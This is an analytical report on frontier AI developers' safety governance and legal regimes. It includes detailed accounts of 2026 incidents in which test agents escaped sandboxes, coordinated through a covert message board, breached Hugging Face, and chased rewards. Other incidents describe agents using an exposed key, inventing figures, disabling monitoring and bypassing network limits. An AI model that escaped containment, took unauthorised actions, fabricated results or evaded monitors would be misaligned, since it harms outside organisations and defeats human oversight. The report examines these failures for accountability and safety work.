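| Developer | Assesses | Advises | Decides | Oversees | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board's Safety and Security Committee | The board |
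| Anthropic | Internal experts | Colleagues, usually also outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board or Trust, by withholding approval when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Testing staff | — | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | AGI Safety Council | — |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | — | — |
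| Microsoft | Testing staff | — | Executive officers or their delegates | The board and internal auditors | — |
| Amazon | Testing staff | — | Senior leaders | — | — |
| xAI | — | — | — | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | — |

A board can normally overrule a chief executive whether or not a safety framework mentions it. A dash in the last column means only that the company hasn't promised to use that power for safety.

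Amazon requires testers to report a model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of building it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. This rule is useful because at least two of the recipients aren't responsible for finishing the model. xAI plans to assign each danger its own risk owner, which would make it clear whom to ask about a failure, but an owner who can't stop a release may be blamed for somebody else's decision.

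### Astra under both sets of rules

OpenAI's decision to release Astra shows how its process works. Once staff could not rule out that the model was Critical for hacking, the framework set out these steps:

1. Staff give the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had.
2. Staff give the group a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or recommend different conditions, such as limited access.
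3. Altman or his delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, with limited access to its hacking abilities.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

If Anthropic had built Astra, a finding like OpenAI's would not by itself have triggered anything. The thresholds in version 3.4 cover chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule to halt development until the company has specified a Critical standard.

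The policy would still apply in other ways. Staff would have to consider whether a model that good at breaking into computers could sabotage Anthropic's own work, which is part of the misalignment threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve the release if the decision fell under the policy. If the model was significantly more capable than any Anthropic had already analysed for risk, the company would have to publish a risk analysis at release. The next Risk Report would also cover the model, and would go to the board and the Trust after the chief executive and the officer had approved it.

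Anthropic guards against hacking in practice, for instance with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, and its policy allows Risk Reports to cover more dangers than the minimum. OpenAI's written rule for this kind of model is much stricter, but one person decides whether the company has met it. Anthropic requires approval from more people than OpenAI does in one important situation.

### How the documents divide the work

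Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has goals in four areas: security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One alignment goal is to study Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining what happens inside the model, and to have red-teamers test whether these methods would find a problem. For safeguards, Anthropic wants its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Its policy work includes advising governments on how to detect and respond to new biological threats early.

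Measurements of dangerous capabilities go into the Risk Reports, so preparedness isn't one of the four areas. Robustness is part of safeguards. Security and alignment also overlap, because Anthropic plans to search its central records of AI development both for signs of intruders and disloyal staff and for training that departs from Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides the work in nearly the same way as the European Code of Practice, which it has to follow.

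| Workstream | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's policy | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Capabilities Report | Identifying and analysing risks | Risk Reports | Commitments on identifying, analysing and accepting risks |
| Security | Security controls | A separate chapter | Security goals | A separate commitment |
| Adversarial robustness | One claim about safeguards against malicious users | Stress tests of safeguards | Part of the safeguards goals | A required quality of safety mitigations |
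| Safety (narrow sense) | Usage monitoring and safeguards against a misaligned model | Safety mitigations | Alignment goals and the rest of safeguards | A commitment on safety mitigations |

Security has its own entry in every column and preparedness has one in most, but robustness has none. In all four texts, robustness is a property that safeguards must have, which is consistent with other teams usually being responsible for safeguards.

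The list of people who can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows a similar division. It includes the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, and the chief information security officer, along with lawyers, the compliance chief and top executives. It doesn't include a head of robustness. OpenAI published the list in May 2026, before the July reorganisation, so the post of head of Preparedness may no longer exist.

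### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would exceed the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold for deaths but not the Preparedness Framework's.

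OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the Frontier Governance Framework applies its relevant parts to legal duties. The lower figures come from California's frontier AI act, which also counts serious injuries towards its total of 50 people.

But OpenAI did not lower its capability thresholds to match. For hacking, the highest tier in the Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold, and the middle biological tier repeats the definition of High. If OpenAI set these thresholds to detect a risk of thousands of deaths, they may be too high to detect a risk of 51 deaths. A model able to help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous at both scales, so the gap matters more for smaller attacks, such as one that disables a single city's emergency services. For those, OpenAI has to rely on the general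 judgement of residual risk that the framework also requires.

The two documents cover different models and risks as well:

- The Frontier Governance Framework uses legal definitions that depend partly on how much computing power went into training. The Preparedness Framework doesn't.
- The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and to some internal models because they might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework also covers powerful agents that only employees use.
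- Harmful manipulation and loss of control are full categories in the Frontier Governance Framework, though most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory and manipulation has no finished tiers at all.

The duty to halt development of a Critical model appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In its legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable, and to continue development only if the risk is judged acceptable. Anthropic separates its documents in a similar way. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses other documents to meet legal requirements that go further, including California's.

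There are sensible reasons for this. A company may be willing to promise more if a mistake won't lead to a lawsuit, and engineers would find a policy full of legal definitions hard to use. But this puts the public at a disadvantage, because the promise to stop is in the document the company can change most easily.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

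The Code has separate commitments on safety mitigations and security mitigations. Safety mitigations must withstand attacks, including jailbreaks. Signatories must also state which attackers their security mitigations are meant to stop. OpenAI's published frameworks don't include this, but the Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of what OpenAI wrote for the Code, so OpenAI may have given the regulator more detail.

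A further commitment requires the signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is sound. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and authority. Under the Code, a senior executive should lead the monitoring, and that person must not also run activities that could create the risk, such as research or product development.

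This rule addresses the main objection to OpenAI's July merger of its safety teams with research. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but its public summary doesn't name the executive in that role. Section 6 of the Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible under California's act and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible under the European Code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. Section 6 refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides.

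So the legal document relies on the voluntary one for the most important question. The Irish board's job is also difficult because it answers for models that people elsewhere in the group train, test and decide to release, and because the parent company can normally replace the subsidiary's directors. Its one advantage is that the Irish company is the legal provider in the EU. The directors could refuse to offer a model there, and they have a reason to ask hard questions if their company would pay the fine.

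### What California's act adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- assesses catastrophic risks and reduces them;
- protects unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders;
- manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around its oversight;
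- makes sure that its staff carry all this out.

The act mainly makes a company's own published promises enforceable. It doesn't set the thresholds or choose the person who decides. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and California's attorney general can bring a case. ITPro reported in November 2026 that the state had sued OpenAI.

A company that must follow what it publishes has a reason to publish less or write more vaguely. A promise to keep risk "within acceptable levels" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training after a certain finding. The act limits this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but a company can cover a subject without promising much. The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. That prohibition could extend to voluntary documents,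 although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Both legal regimes set deadlines for reporting incidents, which the voluntary frameworks do not. In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include the theft of model weights, whether by people or by the model itself.

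When an incident falls under both OpenAI's safety and cybersecurity response plans, the company still has to meet the reporting deadline while staff work out which team is in charge.

California also protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. Anthropic has voluntarily promised similar protection. Its staff can take a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

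### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of its own models. GovAI thinks these reports and the Roadmap make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews by outsiders, who would receive a version with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment.

The policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic can therefore heavily redact a report on a model below the threshold without triggering the requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026, it has been able to request a review of any report, though that review may be private.

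Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous AI and must know how those tests can mislead. Their organisation can't hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. They also shouldn't depend on Anthropic and similar companies for all their income. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers have to protect confidential information, but otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

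The main weakness of these reviews is their timing. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, which ordinarily happens after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Their criticism arrives too late to inform the decision, though it can embarrass the company afterward and influence the next decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and that it may require this later.

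Anthropic also promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would check whether the right people approved a report, but would not judge whether they should have approved it. This would give outsiders evidence on whether the company follows the process described in its policy.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. Its embedded assessors are meant to go further by working inside the company. In September 2026, Altman promised assessors employee-like access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for such work. One principle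 gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

That principle comes from security, where publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. It makes sense for a flaw in a sandbox, but less so for a finding that a model deceives its overseers, because the public may need to know about that before the company has a solution.

The four assessors OpenAI chose in November have quite different jobs, according to thezvi:

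| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
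| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes reviews of how a developer ran its own tests from assessments that use independent methods. Transluce mostly does the first kind, while METR will run its own searches and experiments. Goodfire's work looks more like research help than an audit, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

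Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they can speak to. The company can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, a conflict of interest that the magazine discloses.)

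Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal, but he knows from experience what such an investigation needs.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

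The critics are right that this is less than employee-like access, since an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without the company's approval. But assessors also need enough time to analyze what they are given. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Assessors who have four months to study a narrow question may reach a more reliable answer than assessors who have access to everything for a week.

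A bigger problem, which thezvi notes, is that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may discover whether a model tries to evade its monitors, but nobody from outside will check whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the evidence in time, or whether leadership took its advice. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it hopes to return for about eight weeks and learn how test results affect release decisions. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts the programme towards its promise, in the White House accord of September 2026, to allow independent assessments of its safety controls. It seems obvious that such assessments should cover whether OpenAI follows those controls.

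### Does naming a person make anyone accountable?

Naming the person who decides helps even without any threat of punishment, because staff know whom to convince and that person can't later claim to have thought someone else was responsible. The chief executive's role in Appendix B is clearer in this respect than a rule that leaves the decision to "leadership" or to several councils.

But a person is accountable only if somebody else can find out what they decided and act on it. OpenAI's advisory group can find out but can't act, since the chief executive appoints its members and can ignore its advice. The board can act, though using its power against him may be very difficult. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Although that dispute wasn't about one release, it suggests that a board's formal power over a successful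 chief executive may be of little use if employees and investors take his side.

Anthropic's requirement for a second signature helps only if the Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to sign without risking their job. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, the officer has more formal power than a member of OpenAI's advisory group but is otherwise in much the same position. Anthropic could easily fix this by requiring the Trust's consent to remove the officer.

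The law has the opposite problem. Regulators and courts can impose real penalties, but mainly on companies. A $1 million penalty is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model, and shareholders pay it. Europe's larger fines should matter to a board, but a regulator must first prove a breach, and a developer can dispute the meaning of terms like "acceptable". Making executives personally liable would create a stronger incentive, but it might also encourage them to avoid written warnings so that nobody could prove what they knew.

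Publishing more about each decision would avoid that danger if the company had to record the advice before acting on it. OpenAI already documents the advisory group's recommendations and the reasons for them, and employees can request a summary. It also promises to publish its own reasoning when it releases a major model. It could use one more line in each system card to report what the group recommended, who made the final decision and whether that person followed the advice.

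## Incidents and threats that cross team boundaries

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's rules on who approves a release did not prevent this, its best-known incident of the year, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. Preparedness, security and alignment staff could each have prevented the attack, and each could point to a failure by one of the others.

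### From a hacking test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff ran it without some of the safeguards on the company's public products so they could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

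The agents left one another messages on an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They then used flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from the research prototype, which was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

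None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers but expected the grading program to check how they had found them, so some kept attacking for days. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. But OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that its staff had been seeing warning signs since May.

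| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the board's existence or importance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
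| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Security staff closed the known routes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of login credentials | Staff traced the activity to the Hugging Face attack, blocked the test and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". Missing a sign and failing to act on it need different remedies. Better communication might have helped in May, but on 27 June the people on call already knew about the message board and still let the test run.

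Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed top executives a more general warning months earlier. The employees were worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than a former employee's recollection.

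### Preparedness, security or alignment?

The case against preparedness rests on Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model and so wasn't monitoring it. The technical report gives a slightly different reason, that monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. Either way, staff had underestimated the test's danger.

By 5 July, though, OpenAI had better evidence of the models' hacking ability than any benchmark could provide, because agents had taken control of one of its systems. Anyone responsible for estimating that ability should have heard about the takeover before the tests resumed.

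The Preparedness Framework was also unclear about whether a test like this needed safeguards. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High for hacking, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. If running a test doesn't count as "use", the rule doesn't apply when staff ask the model to hack, which is also when it is most likely to misbehave. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym.

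The argument for faulting the security team is that containment failed. In the team's defence, OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that neither the company nor the software's maker had known about. That defence is reasonable for the first escape but weaker for July, when staff repaired the service much as they would have after a human break-in and then let the agents back in. The agents were online again within a day of the restart, through a new flaw.

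OpenAI identified four kinds of misalignment behind the attack: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Training had encouraged some of this. In one exercise, an agent received a high reward for exploiting a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate. Persistence made the problem worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

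Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority, then carried on. Others left the message board because they judged the activity unethical. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent still broke in, even if it didn't intend to cause damage.

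Heidy Khlaaf, who defines safety as protecting the environment from a system, objected to calling the models "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported that she blamed faulty reward functions and said few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Her objection is useful because "rogue" suggests the models had a will of their own, when OpenAI had trained them to pursue a score and then told them to hack. But her explanation doesn't absolve the alignment staff, whose job includes addressing faulty rewards.

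The incident also involved a failure that robustness staff are responsible for preventing. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. This closely resembles an indirect prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another of OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

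CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI's technical report has a chapter of lessons for alignment and another for security, but none for preparedness, which is strange because the accident happened while staff were measuring a dangerous capability.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity to test whether its new monitoring would have helped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but staff had already studied the incident in detail and used what they learned to improve their monitors. Somebody also has to stop the test in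 response to an alarm, and nobody did so after the alarm on 27 June.

The simplest way to prevent the attack would have been to keep the tests switched off after 5 July. That required no new technology, only someone with the authority to ask why the agents had taken over the service and wait for an answer. OpenAI hasn't publicly said who approved the restart. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was not closely involved. Their accounts don't establish that either Brockman or Stuckey approved the restart.

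Outside investigators didn't examine most of the earlier warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The tests had resumed on 7 July.

### Which response plan applies?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the attack, mentions two emergency plans. The AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers a broad range of safety incidents, and the Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan covers "certain cybersecurity incidents". The framework doesn't explain which takes precedence.

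The safety plan should apply under the framework's own definitions, because "loss of control" includes a model evading its developer's controls. But the agents also stole passwords and took over servers, which a cybersecurity plan is meant to address. A further complication is that the framework covers unreleased models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

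OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. A security response mainly establishes how an intruder got in and whether the way in is closed. If the intruder is a model that the company is about to run again, rather than a person outside the company, staff also need to know why it attacked and whether it will do so again. The July responders resumed the tests without answering these questions.

OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". In August it said it was adding a protocol for misalignment to the safety plan. The protocol will specify which signs staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause the work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

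Putting misalignment under the safety plan makes sense, because a misaligned model stays misaligned after someone fixes the flaw it used. But security tools raised the alarms on 27 June and 19 July, and in the first hour after an alarm, staff may not know whether they are dealing with a person or a model. OpenAI has partly allowed for this by including security signals among the protocol's triggers. Security staff will still have to hand over an incident, or at least share it, before they fully understand it.

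Hugging Face had a simpler decision because somebody had broken into its systems. It treated the event as an intrusion and called law enforcement. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but his staff had to clean the same servers regardless of intent.

On 16 September OpenAI added a separate framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. In one of the six incidents, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented some and presented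 them as real. The same attempt to answer a routine question therefore involved unauthorised access, which would interest security staff, and invented figures, which would interest safety staff.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Models from developers other than OpenAI have also attacked real organisations. Claude models escaped testing and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Frenkel and colleagues wrote that Google and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

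When a test is misconfigured, the people who set it up bear more of the blame for a breach. A model doesn't need exceptional skill to get through a barrier that somebody left open, so a capability assessment would not necessarily have predicted the breach. It might have been prevented if a second person had checked the configuration.

Whether alignment failed as well depends on whether the model had evidence that its target was real. If testers tell a model to attack a practice network and accidentally connect it to a real one, it may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. A human tester could make the same mistake, though a careful one would stop after noticing an unfamiliar company's name. The rule OpenAI added to its Model Spec in October addresses this situation by requiring models to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise.

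But preparedness staff need the model to attack the practice target as hard as it can, or they will underestimate its ability. They must therefore specify exactly which systems it may attack, and security staff must make sure it can't reach any others. If either group gets its part wrong, only the model's caution protects the real company.

### OpenAI's September training incident

The next important failure at OpenAI came during training, on 20 September. An agent trying to identify the author of a blog post from some clues got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The task was harmless, and the immediate damage seems to have been slight.

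This time monitoring was running, and it flagged the breach after about 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the run for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the "kill switch" had failed.

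If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied here, staff stopped the run more than an hour and a half late. The company also found earlier cases where agents had reached outside services and monitors had underrated the danger. Some reviews had treated an agent's failure to find what it was looking for as a sign that it had not got out.

Containment failed again, and so did alignment, since the agent bypassed a restriction to finish its task. But the delay had more to do with operating procedures, which don't clearly belong to any of the four workstreams. Researchers run the training job, security staff guard the network and safety staff judge the model's behaviour, but someone also needs the authority and a working method to turn the job off.

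OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November account. It decided not to resume training the model involved, and added two independent barriers, either of which should be enough to block the route the agent had used. Its new shutdown system, Control Room, works through the computers that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

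Control Room carries out an order to stop quickly, but it doesn't get anyone to give the order sooner. OpenAI has also recommended that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That wouldn't have helped in September, because somebody acknowledged the alert within minutes. An automatic pause that only a reviewer could lift would have worked better, though false alarms would cause more interruptions.

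### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it created a public nuisance by endangering public safety. His office said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This accusation covers preparedness, security and monitoring, but the state doesn't need to decide which team was at fault because it is suing the company.

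The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as reported in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

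The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered subpoenas with only a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

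The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support Pusateri's claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether OpenAI's incident was foreseeable. That depends on what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI can reasonably argue that nobody could have predicted the particular flaws its agents would exploit. But after late June it knew that agents in the same test were attacking its systems, so it is harder for the company to argue that another attempt was unforeseeable. The strongest public evidence for the state's case comes from OpenAI's own technical report. A company that expects prosecutors to use its reports this way may publish less unless the law requires disclosure.

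### Do the four layers replace the workstreams?

OpenAI has described its protections in three ways since the attack. On 18 August it listed monitoring, alignment and security. On 26 August its technical report added incident response. On 18 November it organised them into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

| Layer | What it does | Who mainly supplies it |
|---|---|---|
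| Alignment | Makes the model less likely to attempt harm | Safety staff (narrow sense) and the people who train the model |
| Sandboxing | Limits what the model can reach | Security staff |
| Blocking safeguards | Stop a dangerous request or action | Safety staff, who write the rules, and robustness staff, who test them |
| Monitoring | Detects trouble so that people can intervene | Safety, security and research staff |

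Preparedness belongs in the safety review between stages, where OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. It isn't one of the four layers because measuring a danger doesn't stop it. Those layers mostly limit what a model does while OpenAI controls it, so they leave out one of the security staff's important jobs, protecting the weights from theft.

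The layers therefore supplement the workstreams. OpenAI still needs people who understand networks to build a sandbox and people who understand training to correct a reward, and its misalignment protocol explicitly involves alignment, safety and security teams. But a security team can report that its sandbox passed every test, and an alignment team can report that the model usually behaves well, without anyone asking what happens if both are slightly wrong. The review between stages is supposed to cover that question.

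The four layers also need to fail independently, because layers that fail together add little protection. Monitoring, for instance, depends partly on alignment, since monitors work best when a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. OpenAI calls this monitorability and now tests for it during training and before deployment. A single training flaw could weaken both layers if it makes a model more willing to cheat and less likely to mention it.

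OpenAI's September guidelines apply similar thinking to a single training run, asking for a written safety argument before frontier training continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not internal or external deployment. Their recommendations include penalising models that exploit their test environments and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

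The guidelines also change who can block a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that several senior leaders, such as the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. The Safety Advisory Group has less power over releases, because it can only advise on them. But OpenAI's head of safety has reported to a research executive since July, so these vetoes are less independent than they look. Giving the chief information security officer a veto would add somebody from outside research.

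The leaders in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. They are the right people to motivate because they control the schedule. But managers may be slower to classify a problem as an incident if doing so could hurt their reviews. OpenAI could reduce that risk by judging managers on how quickly they report and stop problems, rather than on how few they have.

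A safety case might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. To resume the tests on 7 July, somebody would have had to write down why the sandbox would hold and explain the agents' behaviour since May. That would have put the observations from May and June together in front of people with the power to refuse. But the same person could also have written, in good faith, that security staff had closed every known route out and rebuilt the service, and reviewers might well have accepted this. In fact, the agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed.
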